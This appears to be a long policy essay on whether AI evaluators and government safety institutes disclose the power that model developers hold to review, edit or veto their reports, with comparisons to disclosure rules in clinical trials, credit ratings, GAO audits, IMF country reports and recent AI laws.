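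Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove posts from the company's platforms, shows the weakness of voluntary funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so it can't take that money back after a decision it dislikes. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. They want legislators to require companies to contribute to a fund. A separately governed administrator would assign evaluators and, without seeing their findings, pay them as they completed agreed stages of the work. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't choose the one likely to be most lenient. As the closest equivalent to Gujarat's rechecking, the fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original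 evaluator could veto its use.

Alternatively, a public body could appoint private auditors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) finds that this reduces conflicts of interest, though an auditor might still sell other services to the company it audits. The extra bureaucracy could cause delays, and private auditors might get less access to sensitive evidence than a public authority would.

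A fund that only paid evaluators would do least about the dependence that METR describes. METR already refuses fees, so the fund would have no developer fee to replace. It could replace free credit by buying tokens at the public price, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model, internal transcripts or a conversation with the engineers, because the developer doesn't sell them. The power to assign evaluators matters more. If a company had to admit whichever qualified evaluator the administrator sent, an evaluator's access wouldn't depend on how favorable its reports were. That would require an enforceable duty to give access, and the contract would still have to limit what the company could cut from the text.

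Until such a duty exists, evaluators can only partly reduce their dependence on developers. They can keep doing enough work that needs no developer's permission, as Redwood apparently does. They can also mark a company down for refusing access, so that secrecy doesn't protect a poor performer, but this can make their ratings less credible to the company's staff. Buck says this happened when AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies on safety, gave Google a low mark on security for disclosing little. Some staff at Google DeepMind, who knew more about the company's security than the raters did, found the ratings less credible as a result.

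## What government institutes disclose about developers' review

Like nonprofit evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depend on developers for access to the unreleased models they test. At the end of 2024, when both were called AI Safety Institutes, they published two joint reports. They disclosed that the developers had seen early results, but did not explain in the introductions or methodology sections whether the developers had any power over the text.

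### The joint reports of 2024

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and published their report on 19 November. Each institute ran its own tests, which together covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. In one sentence of the introduction, the institutes state that they "shared their initial findings with Anthropic prior to the model's release." In their December report on OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) repeated the sentence with OpenAI's name in place of Anthropic's.

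That sentence is about findings, not a draft. It would be true whether Anthropic received the results only as a warning, with no right of review, or later had to approve the whole report. METR's notes on OpenAI's models, by contrast, name the team that reviewed the text and the power it had. Neither joint report mentions a right to comment on, cut or approve the text in its introduction or methodology. The developers may have had no such right, or the institutes may not have thought it worth mentioning. If a right existed, it was probably in the access agreements, which the institutes mention in the Claude report when they plan further tests after release "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies".

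Anthropic had the initial findings at least four weeks before publication, long enough to comment. The institutes describe one kind of correction, fixing a few bugs in the test tasks while reviewing the results, but they don't say who found the bugs. If Anthropic found them, that would be a good use of factual comment, and disclosing it would not harm readers. The US Government Accountability Office, for example, routinely prints an audited agency's comments in its reports.

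Developers had less to soften in the joint reports than in METR's, because the institutes mostly published scores and avoided verdicts. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model was safe or fit for release. On Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested. Outsiders could run the same challenges once o1 was on sale, although the institutes had tested an early version that had fewer safeguards and some trouble using software tools.

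The British hacking results are harder to check because only 15 of UK AISI's 47 challenges came from public sources and the rest were private. Readers have to take the institute's word that o1 solved 79% of the "technical non-expert" challenges, compared with 90% for the best other model. This part of the report is closer to an attestation, so a developer's say over it would matter more.

The Claude report also openly withholds the British institute's biology findings: "UK AISI is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time." The American institute did publish biology results, from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The British statement is better than leaving the subject out, since readers know that findings exist, but it gives no reason. UK AISI may have wanted to keep hazardous details from people who would misuse them, or may not have finished its analysis.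 Anthropic or someone in government may have objected. Readers can't treat the gap as bad news about the model without knowing the reason.

A joint report could affect developers other than the one that supplied the new model. The institutes compared Claude with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, which were already on sale, and later compared o1 with two versions of Claude. For the Claude report, they tuned their test agents mainly for Claude, which could have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, and they warned that the comparison was not reliable. The sentence about sharing findings mentions only Anthropic. OpenAI had at least as much reason to check the comparison, but readers don't learn whether it had the chance.

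### Four ways a government finding reaches the public

The joint reports are named reports made with a developer's cooperation. Government findings can also reach readers in other forms, and who can change the wording depends on the form.

| Form | Who, besides the institute, could change the words | What a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Named report made with the developer's cooperation | The government, and the developer if the agreement allows | That the developer cooperated, but not its powers unless the institute states them |
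| Institute's finding summarised in a system card | The developer, which writes the card | Who wrote the summary, and what it left out if the institute publishes its own report |
| Trends report that does not name models | The government, and any developer whose agreement covers its results | Very little, including which developers had a stake in the text |
| Test of a released model without its developer | The government | That the developer had no say, if the institute explains how it got the model |

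System cards can leave out government findings. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* told readers that the two institutes had tested the new Claude before release. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) also reported that both institutes had evaluated a version of o1, but added that the evaluations were "not included in this report". The public could still read the findings, because the institutes published them that month. But someone who read only the card learned that two governments had tested the model but not what they found, and many people would find the fact of testing reassuring whatever the results were.

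A summary from OpenAI would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI could truthfully have written that o1 beat every other model on the American hacking test, or that it did worse than the best of them on the easier British challenges. The first statement would appeal to customers who want a capable model, and the second to people worried about misuse. Readers could have noticed what OpenAI had left out only by reading the institutes' report, so a developer's summary is much easier to trust when the institute also publishes its own account.

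A trends report combines results for several developers' models without naming the models. Developers have little reason to object to a statement that nobody can connect to them, so an institute may be able to publish results in this form that a developer would otherwise ask it to withhold. But readers can't tell whether a developer had its results removed, or whether including them would change the trend. They also can't use the report to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to buy.

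An institute can test a released model without the developer's involvement, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen. But testing a model after its release does not prove that the developer was uninvolved. In the Claude report, the institutes expected to test models after release under their agreements with the companies, perhaps because they wanted more than an ordinary customer gets. An institute therefore needs to say whether an agreement covered the test, even if anyone could have bought access to the same model.

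This form also leaves the government as the only outside influence on the wording. A government may welcome an unflattering report on a foreign rival's model but prefer a gentler one on a model from a domestic company that ministers are promoting. Readers therefore can't assume that the wording was free of outside influence just because the developer had no say in it.

### Public money, voluntary access and freedom of information

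Public funding frees government institutes from one pressure on evaluators that charge developers, the risk of losing a fee for reporting "serious gaps". The US centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Politicians control that money, though, and developers can lobby them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That request isn't sinister, but a company unhappy with a finding could lobby for cuts.

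Access is still voluntary, as it is for METR. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI also said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. So even if the joint reports had set out the developers' rights in full, readers could not assume the same terms applied in 2026.

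A developer may find it harder to refuse a government than a nonprofit, since the government can also regulate it and buy its products. This gives a government institute some bargaining power over publication that METR lacks. The institute may not use that power to get a more candid report, though, because the government may care more about seeing the model early than about telling the public what the institute found.

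Freedom-of-information law lets anyone ask a US agency, but not a private organisation such as METR, for a developer's comments on a draft. Under the Freedom of Information Act, however, agencies can withhold classified information, confidential commercial information and many internal deliberations. The British act has similar exemptions, though for several of them officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure. Someone trying to reconstruct how "serious gaps" became "areas for improvement" could therefore be refused both the company's comments, as commercially confidential, and the institute's drafts, as internal.

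A dispute over a related document shows how slow the process can be. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models but did not release it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

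The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The case is about the rules for testing, not the results or a developer's edits. Still, getting even part of the rules took a lawsuit, so a request for the correspondence behind one sentence in a report is unlikely to be quick. Readers get METR's footnotes with the report itself, though the footnotes disclose less than a court could order.

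### The state's own power to withhold

The government, not a developer, imposed the biggest known restriction on what the US centre publishes. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, June 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and was still not publishing its research.

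Readers can infer almost nothing about a particular model from this silence. A missing report suggests adverse findings when a developer blocks only adverse reports, but not when officials stop every report. Readers can distinguish the two cases only if they know that officials stopped all reports, and in this case they learned that from journalists' unnamed sources. If officials later allowed some reports through, readers would again have to wonder why the others were missing.

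Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an institute can gain influence within government and still lose some of its freedom to speak publicly. The fear about altered findings is unconfirmed, but few people would be able to tell if it happened.

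The centre also has less protection than it could. It has had no permanent head since a director resigned after a few months in 2026, so the head of its parent institute also runs it. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, found that the centre's parent department, Commerce, removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The story is about the Census Bureau, not AI, and doesn't show that anyone has interfered with a model evaluation. But staff at the centre who objected to a political edit would have one less rule to cite.

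Governments have good reasons to withhold some findings. A report on how a model helps with hacking might reveal a weakness in software that hospitals still use. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the American hacking tests on o1, and people in such jobs may recognise a danger that an AI researcher would miss. But officials sometimes can't explain a security reason without revealing the information they are protecting, so a reader who sees only that something was left out can't tell whether officials were taking a sensible precaution or trying to spare a minister or a company embarrassment.

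A statement about the developer's powers would not cover changes made by others in government. Suppose a government institute writes that a developer's monitoring has "serious gaps" and sends the developer only a courtesy draft, and the developer requests no changes. The institute's parent department, which is about to announce a large contract with the developer, then changes "serious gaps" to "areas for improvement". The institute could truthfully tell readers that the developer had no power over the text and requested no changes. To avoid misleading them, it would also have to say whether anyone in government outside the evaluation team could change or stop the report.

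### What the institutes tell other evaluators to disclose

The institutes also advise other evaluators on what to report, through a ten-member network that includes the UK, the US, Canada and the EU. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed in February 2026 that evaluators should report their methods, choices and reasons clearly enough for others to repeat the work. They left open what information evaluators should share and how flexible a standard report template should be. A template could easily include a line about who reviewed the text.

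In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice guide. The guide doesn't mention review by developers, conflicts of interest or who may edit a report. Its narrow scope partly explains these omissions. It covers automated tests that an evaluator takes from elsewhere, but not the interpretation of results, where a developer is most likely to argue over wording. UK AISI expects further guidance, with particular attention to AI agents (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

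In its guide, the network does ask evaluators to document changes to the tests themselves. An evaluator who adjusts a prompt should record what changed, why, and how the change affected the results. Readers would need much the same information about a sentence that changed after a developer saw it. The network evidently thinks small, undocumented changes to a test can mislead people, and there is no obvious reason to be less careful with the conclusions.

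Its glossary also describes preregistration, in which evaluators settle their approach before they collect data. In AI testing, this includes reviewing and approving "draft reports of results" before work with the model begins. The glossary doesn't specify who approves them. If the evaluator alone approved the draft and then published it, readers could see which headings and planned comparisons were missing from the final report. A developer with a say at this stage would at least comment before knowing whether the results were embarrassing. However, preregistration could not settle in advance how an unexpected finding would be worded.

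The Canadian guidance comes closer to addressing developers' review. ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and to signal conflicts of interest "in the production and reporting of the evaluation results". The guidance doesn't mention developers reviewing the text, and discusses them mainly as recipients of the results who may need more detail than the public to fix vulnerabilities. A developer's right to approve the text plainly affects the reporting of results, so an evaluator that took the advice seriously would disclose it. But another evaluator could write only "we tested this model under an agreement with its developer" and reasonably believe it had complied.

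ISED includes government agencies among the evaluators it addresses, but its advice on conflicts of interest concerns the evaluator's relationship with the model's developer or deployer, the evaluator's interests, and its "positioning in the ecosystem". An institute could follow that advice without telling readers that its own ministry can stop a report.

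## How medicine, credit rating and public audit disclose the same power

Like AI evaluators, people in other fields publish judgements that an interested party has seen in draft. Drug companies review papers about the trials they pay for, and borrowers see their credit ratings before publication. US government agencies comment on audits of their work, and governments ask the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to correct or delete parts of its reports on their economies. In each field, readers are told something about the interested party's role. In medicine, researchers have also checked whether these disclosures were true.

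### What trial papers left out

A drug company that wants to test a medicine on patients (the sponsor) usually pays doctors at hospitals and universities (the investigators) to run the trial. The trial plan, or protocol, often states who owns the data and whether the company must approve a paper before the investigators submit it to a journal. An ethics committee has to approve the protocol and keeps a copy, so anyone with access to the committee's files can compare the company's rights under the protocol with what the paper disclosed about them.

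Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, the Danish version of a paper in the American medical journal JAMA, compared the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials from 1994 and 1995 with the resulting papers. In 22 of the trials, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 protocols contained other constraints, which leaves at most four trials in which the investigators could publish freely. None of the papers mentioned these constraints. The company could also see results as they came in during 16 trials, and could stop another 16 at any time for any reason.

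Gornall (2009) reports in *Industry attack on academics* that the researchers used Danish files because they couldn't get access to protocols in the UK. A national drug industry body publicly attacked the study and formally accused the researchers of scientific misconduct. But a different team then found much the same thing in other countries.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols for trials with some industry involvement. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved them between 2000 and 2003. Of these protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and in 393 of those (86%) the company could reject or at least review any paper. Only 39 left the investigators free to publish, and the other 24 referred to separate documents that Kasenda's team couldn't see.

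Kasenda and colleagues then found 240 papers for trials in which the company had a right to reject or review. Of these, 45 (fewer than one in five) reported the company's right, 177 did not mention any agreement, and 18 suggested that the investigators had been free to publish.

Papers that suggested there were no constraints often misled readers more than silence would have. The researchers could check 25 such papers against their protocols, and 18 of the protocols contained a constraint. Some of the investigators may have been describing what the company did, when readers would have wanted to know what it could have done. Readers could similarly misread an AI evaluator's assurance that a developer's review changed nothing as meaning that the developer had no power to change anything.

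Kasenda and colleagues did not ask investigators whether companies had used their rights, so they couldn't estimate how much these agreements changed or delayed papers. They had also planned to count vetoes separately from rights to review and comment, but merged the two because the protocols were so ambiguously worded. Readers of an AI report that says only that the developer "reviewed" it likewise can't tell whether the developer had a veto or only a right to review and comment.

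A company may hold a veto for years before it needs to use it. In the best-known case, Betty Dong and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper versions of the thyroid drug Synthroid worked as well as the brand. Their contract required the manufacturer's written consent to publish. They withdrew the paper in 1995, shortly before JAMA was due to print it, and it did not appear until 1997. A JAMA editorial concluded that researchers should not sign contracts that let sponsors veto publication, as Pink Sheet's *SYNTHROID DONG STUDY "LESSONS LEARNED"* reported. OpenAI's published clause on written approval is of the same type.

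### What editors and registries ask for

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, has tried to limit sponsors' powers as well as disclose them. ICMJE's *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* (2001) accepts that a sponsor might review a manuscript for a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, so that it can file for patents, but rejects any obstacle to publishing the full results, including unfavourable data.

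ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) advises authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their ability to analyse the data and publish independently. An article should explain the sponsor's role in the design, data, analysis and writing, and declare "any restrictions regarding the submission of the report for publication" or state that there were none. A journal may ask to see the contract in confidence. ICMJE (2026) added that contracts for sponsored research should expressly give authors access to the supporting data.

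The other main rule is CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, which includes the role of funders in the trial's design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, add that authors should state whether the funder controlled the final decision on any of these, and say so if the funder had no direct involvement. The checklist treats free drugs as support to be reported alongside money. An AI evaluator following the same rule would report free computing credit even if it took no fee.

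CONSORT does not explicitly call for disclosure of whether the company could review the manuscript, but a companion guideline for protocols does. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, investigators should state before the trial starts whether the sponsor will have the right to review or comment on the paper, and who will make the final decisions. This is a good time to disclose these terms, because nobody yet knows whether the company will like the results.

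Authors have only partly followed these rules. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 200 trials published in 2015, where 89% had a funding statement but only half reported what the funder did. In a separate survey on 200 trials fully funded by industry, authors reported that the funder had been involved in the design and reporting of 87% of the trials and the analysis of 73%.

The companies' powers seem to have changed even less than the disclosure of them. *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) examined 42 Danish trials that ethics committees approved in 2012 and 2013. Publication was constrained in 29 (91%) of the 32 trials that industry fully sponsored. Gøtzsche and colleagues had found constraints in 91% of the 1990s protocols they studied and 93% of a second set from 2004. In 13 of the 42 newer trials,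 investigators had to comply with the company's comments, and in 21 the company could delay publication. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they couldn't share their detailed data.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of influence affects results. Hopewell and colleagues report a review of earlier studies in which industry-funded trials overstated treatment effects by 5% on average, a difference that could easily have been chance. Where the funder had a lot of influence over the trial, the figure was 12%, and chance was a much less likely explanation. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the right to review a manuscript, because the funders also influenced design and analysis. But it does suggest that knowing how much influence a funder had is more useful to readers than knowing only who paid.

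The United States has tried a different method, a standard form in a public registry. Since September 2008, sponsors that post results on ClinicalTrials.gov have had to disclose any agreement that restricts what investigators may say about those results. The form has two ready-made options for sponsors that can review and delay a text but can't require changes, one for delays of up to 60 days and the other for delays of up to 180. Sponsors describe any other restriction under "Other", in up to 500 characters.

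*Characterizing Sponsor-Imposed Restrictions on Disclosing Results of Clinical Trials* (Williams, Tse and Zarin, 2009) examined what sponsors had entered in the first year. Of 513 studies whose investigators did not work for the sponsor, 415 (81%) had a restriction, and 308 of those fell under "Other", so the ready-made options described only about a quarter of the restrictions. In 59 of the 308, the investigator was not allowed to disclose results at all, and in 19 the sponsor had to consent in writing. In another 103, the sponsor had the much narrower power to change only confidential information or delay disclosure. Another 57 entries were too vague to classify.

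The registry's compulsory question, with a fixed place for the answer, got sponsors to admit to powers that journal papers had mostly left out. But whoever designed the answer options assumed sponsors would hold fairly weak rights. A form for AI evaluations that offered only "courtesy draft" and "confidentiality review" would have the same fault, and vetoes would end up in the free text.

### A rating the borrower saw first

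Credit rating agencies grade how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, so an agency that gives a low grade may lose a customer. Under EU law the agency must tell the borrower the main grounds for a rating at least a full working day before publication. The borrower can then point out factual errors but has no right to approve the rating.

The agency must then tell investors about the exchange. Under the text on the website of ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, a published rating must say whether it was disclosed "to that rated entity or related third party and amended following that disclosure". The UK's *Rules on the presentation of credit ratings and rating outlooks* contain the same requirement. Agencies usually meet it with a stock sentence. Moody's, for example, commonly states that it issued a rating "with no amendment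 resulting from that disclosure".

This would be the easiest rule for an AI evaluator to copy. In their two joint reports, the British and American institutes disclosed that the developers had seen initial findings, which meets half of the rule. They could have met the other half by adding one clause on whether anything changed as a result.

An agency could write "amended" whether it had corrected a date or raised a grade, so readers would not know what had changed. This matters less for credit ratings than for AI evaluations, because the grade comes from a published scale and investors can compare it with the borrower's accounts and with other agencies' grades. If an AI evaluator replaced "serious gaps" with "areas for improvement" and wrote "amended", readers would know that the text had changed but not whether it had become harsher or milder. The EU rule also refers to amending the rating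 or its outlook, so an agency might reasonably think the rule did not cover a gentler explanation of the same grade.

It is hard to say how well the notice works. Nobody outside the agency and the borrower can routinely compare the two versions the way Kasenda and colleagues compared protocols with papers. The supervisor, ESMA, can in principle, because agencies must keep their internal records and their communications about ratings for at least five years and show them to ESMA on request. An agency that falsely wrote "no amendment" would therefore leave evidence in its own files. AI evaluators also keep drafts and emails, but no supervisor is entitled to ask for them.

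Two other EU rules address problems that a notice on a published rating can't solve. A borrower could ask several agencies for a preliminary rating, hire the most generous one and never mention the others. One rule therefore requires agencies to list on their websites every borrower or debt instrument submitted to them for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the borrower never orders a final one. Under such a rule, an AI evaluator could not let a developer withdraw in secret, and readers would know when a report was missing.

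The second rule concerns dependence on clients. An agency's fee may not depend on the grade it gives, and the agency must publicly name any rated entity that provides more than 5% of its annual revenue. Apollo Research's published norms meet the fee standard but not the disclosure standard.

The regulation exempts private ratings that a client orders for its own use and does not intend to publish (European Union, 2024, consolidated text). Confidential reports to AI developers are the closest equivalent, and a rule modelled on this one would not cover them until somebody quoted them in public.

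### An audit with the agency's reply in the back

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It sends the agency a draft and usually allows seven to 30 days for comments. The agency can object to anything, including the tone, but GAO decides what to change and publishes the report whether or not the agency agrees. Federal law also bars GAO from delaying a report because the agency has not commented in time. METR's published terms with OpenAI contained no such protection.

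GAO normally prints the agency's formal letter in an appendix and responds to it in the report. Where the two disagree, GAO explains why it kept its finding. The law also requires the final report to state any significant change GAO made to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of the agency's comments, and the reason for the change.

Under these rules, the company with the faulty monitor could write a letter arguing that "serious gaps" was unfair because the evaluator had tested an old version. If the evaluator disagreed, readers would see the phrase, the letter and the evaluator's answer. If it agreed and wrote "areas for improvement" instead, it would have to say that it had changed its finding and why. Readers could then judge whether the company had a good point or had simply complained.

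GAO doesn't publish all of its exchanges with agencies. It goes over its facts with agency officials before it finishes the draft, and in many reports it notes that it incorporated "technical comments" "as appropriate" without listing them. A technical comment may correct the name of an office or suggest a softer verb. GAO's duty to disclose significant changes should cover the softer verb if it matters, but GAO decides which changes are significant, just as METR decides which redactions are important to its conclusions.

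The printed letters show that agencies disagree with GAO in public and can't stop its reports. They don't show how many findings GAO softened before anyone wrote a letter. To estimate that, someone would have to compare drafts with final reports across many audits.

When an agency considers some details too sensitive to publish, GAO may issue a restricted report for people cleared to read it and a separate public version. In the public version, GAO states that a fuller one exists and describes in general terms what it left out. An evaluator with hazardous findings about a model could do the same if someone other than the developer were there to receive the full text.

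### A country report with listed grounds for deletion

IMF economists visit most member countries about once a year and write a report on the economy. The government can propose corrections and deletions before publication, but the IMF's transparency policy does not accept political embarrassment as a reason for either. Corrections are mainly for factual errors and passages that misstate the government's own views. Deletions are mainly for information that could move markets, such as a frank discussion of a weak bank, and for policies the government has not yet announced.

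Of the rights to redact on listed grounds, the IMF's looks like the best fit for AI evaluations, since the grounds could cover trade secrets and hazardous details instead of bank runs and unannounced devaluations. The IMF decides whether a government's request fits the grounds, and it can decline to publish if the deletions would damage the report too badly. Its Executive Board, which represents the member countries, discusses the report without those deletions, so readers besides the author and the government know what the public is missing. METR had a similar role when it compared the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

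The government also has a stronger power than any of these, because the IMF generally needs its consent to publish a country report at all. Most governments consent, partly because a refusal would make investors suspicious, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict when everyone knows that a report exists. For some large loans, the IMF also expects the borrower to agree to publication before its management recommends approval.

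Published reports carry a standard notice that the transparency policy "allows for the deletion of market-sensitive information" and of plans disclosed too early. Readers can learn from it what deletions the government was entitled to request, but not whether any were made, because the same notice appears on reports with and without deletions. The EU rating notice has the opposite weakness, since it covers what happened in one case but not what the rules allowed. The government may publish its own statement alongside the report, but its requests for deletions normally stay private.

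IMF staff have softened their own drafts even though member countries can have text deleted only on listed grounds, which don't include a warning being unwelcome. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why the institution had given so little warning of the 2008 financial crisis. It concluded that self-censorship had been a significant factor even where nobody applied overt political pressure, and that many staff saw limits on how critical they could be of the largest member countries. The economists knew they would have to work with those countries afterwards, as METR's investigators knew they would with OpenAI when they wrote about it.

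### Where the comparison breaks down

| Field | Who may ask for changes | On what grounds | What the reader is told | Is the exchange published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | The company sponsoring the trial | Whatever the contract allows, up to a full veto | In principle, the sponsor's role and any restrictions; in practice, often neither | No |
| EU credit ratings | The borrower | Factual errors | Whether the agency showed it the rating and then amended it | No, but the supervisor can see the records |
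| GAO audits | The audited agency | Any, though GAO decides | Significant changes made because of comments, and why | Formal comments and GAO's reply, but not usually technical comments |
| IMF country reports | The government | Errors for corrections; mainly market sensitivity and unannounced plans for deletions | That the policy permits deletions, but not normally whether there were any | The government's own statement, but not its requests |

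GAO's procedure is the most informative of the four and the hardest for an AI evaluator to copy. GAO has a legal right to agencies' records and can go to court for them, so an agency that dislikes one report must still give auditors access the next year. Countries that join the IMF likewise accept a duty to consult with it and give it information. An AI developer that dislikes seeing its objections published can stop inviting the evaluator, which cannot go to court to get access.

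Credit rating is closer to AI evaluation in this respect, because EU disclosure rules bind the agency but don't force the borrower to cooperate. If a borrower refuses, the agency can still rate it from published accounts, and a company with no rating may have to pay more to borrow. An evaluator can similarly test a released model without the developer's cooperation, but not one that is still inside the company. Developers, however, have so far been able to sell models without an outside assessment.

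Drug companies need trial results to get a medicine approved, and they have to give regulators far more data than appears in a journal. A misleading paper can still harm patients whose doctors rely on it, but regulators provide another check. For an AI model, the published attestation may be the only outside judgement, which makes any hidden power over its wording more serious.

It would also be hard to repeat Kasenda and colleagues' work for AI evaluations. They could catch 18 papers giving a false impression because ethics committees had kept the protocols and given researchers access to them. Only the developer and the evaluator have copies of the contract between them, so outsiders couldn't find out even if half of all evaluators' statements about their independence were wrong. Journals' right to see an author's contract in confidence would partly make up for this, but evaluators mostly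 publish on their own websites, where no editor can ask for it.

Compelled access matters much less for stating what the developer was entitled to do, because that statement reveals nothing about the model and the evaluator needs no further access to write it. The obstacle is the contract. OpenAI's published definition of confidential information includes the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator bound by it would need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers that OpenAI had a veto. METR and Redwood avoided this problem by getting OpenAI to agree, before they began the Hugging Face investigation, that it could not redact an outline of the terms.

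## What AI standards, laws and proposals ask for

A private contract between the developer and the evaluator normally determines who may edit a report, so a rule about editing works only if it is written into the contract or overrides it. Legislators have begun to require outside assessments of the most capable AI models, but have largely left the two parties to settle the wording of the assessor's report. The most precise language on editing is in voluntary standards, proposals and evaluators' own policies, which developers are free to ignore.

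### Laws that bring in an outside assessor

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. They can show that they comply by signing and following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues' *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). A developer is excused if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it tried and failed to appoint a qualified evaluator.

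The appendix covers who does the testing but not who may edit the evaluator's report. The Code comes closer to addressing this in its rules on the report that a developer sends to the EU's AI Office about each model. That report has to include or link to outside evaluators' available reports, to the extent that existing confidentiality obligations let the evaluators keep control over publication. The Code therefore favours evaluators' control but lets a contract limit it. An evaluator that had accepted OpenAI's published clause on written approval would have little control over publication.

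The AI Office may narrow this gap when it spells out what "independent" means. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that in July 2026 the office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". A right to approve a report could reasonably count as operational influence. But the score would describe the evaluator as a whole, and a developer's rights can change from one contract to the next. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish in June 2026 but not in May, so a single score would have misdescribed one of the two reports. The AI Office calls its views provisional, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a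 workshop on evaluators who work inside companies.

Illinois has gone further by requiring annual audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The central duty, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that section of the law.

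That sentence makes the developer the auditor's client and sets no rule on who may edit the audit report. Who writes the published summary matters as much, because a developer that writes it can turn an auditor's "serious gaps" into "areas for improvement" without changing the audit itself. The audit also covers less than readers may assume. The law requires developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor that thought a company's monitoring was poor could still correctly find that the company had complied with the law.

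California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require an outside assessor. Large developers must describe their approach to using third parties and report how far third parties were involved in assessing each new model. In documents they publish to comply with the law, developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. They must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

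This rule requires a developer to explain cuts to its own documents, such as its framework, but not cuts it gets an evaluator to make to an outside report. Extending the rule to those cuts would be easy. The five-year requirement would be especially useful, because it would give a regulator something to compare with the published text if a dispute arose later.

### The evaluators' shared standard

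A group of evaluators including SecureBio wrote AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independent assessments. It includes a checklist, which METR completed for its Frontier Risk Report. Two of its conditions are that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". SecureBio also lists analytic autonomy among the standard's aims. In SecureBio's own work, that autonomy includes choosing the methods.

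A developer can have a veto over a report without controlling the organisation that wrote it. OpenAI doesn't run METR or pay it fees, but METR needed OpenAI's approval for its text on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator in that position could truthfully confirm that it meets the condition about organisational and financial control, and a reader might assume that the developer had no say over the text either. Evaluators therefore need to disclose any developer control over the text separately.

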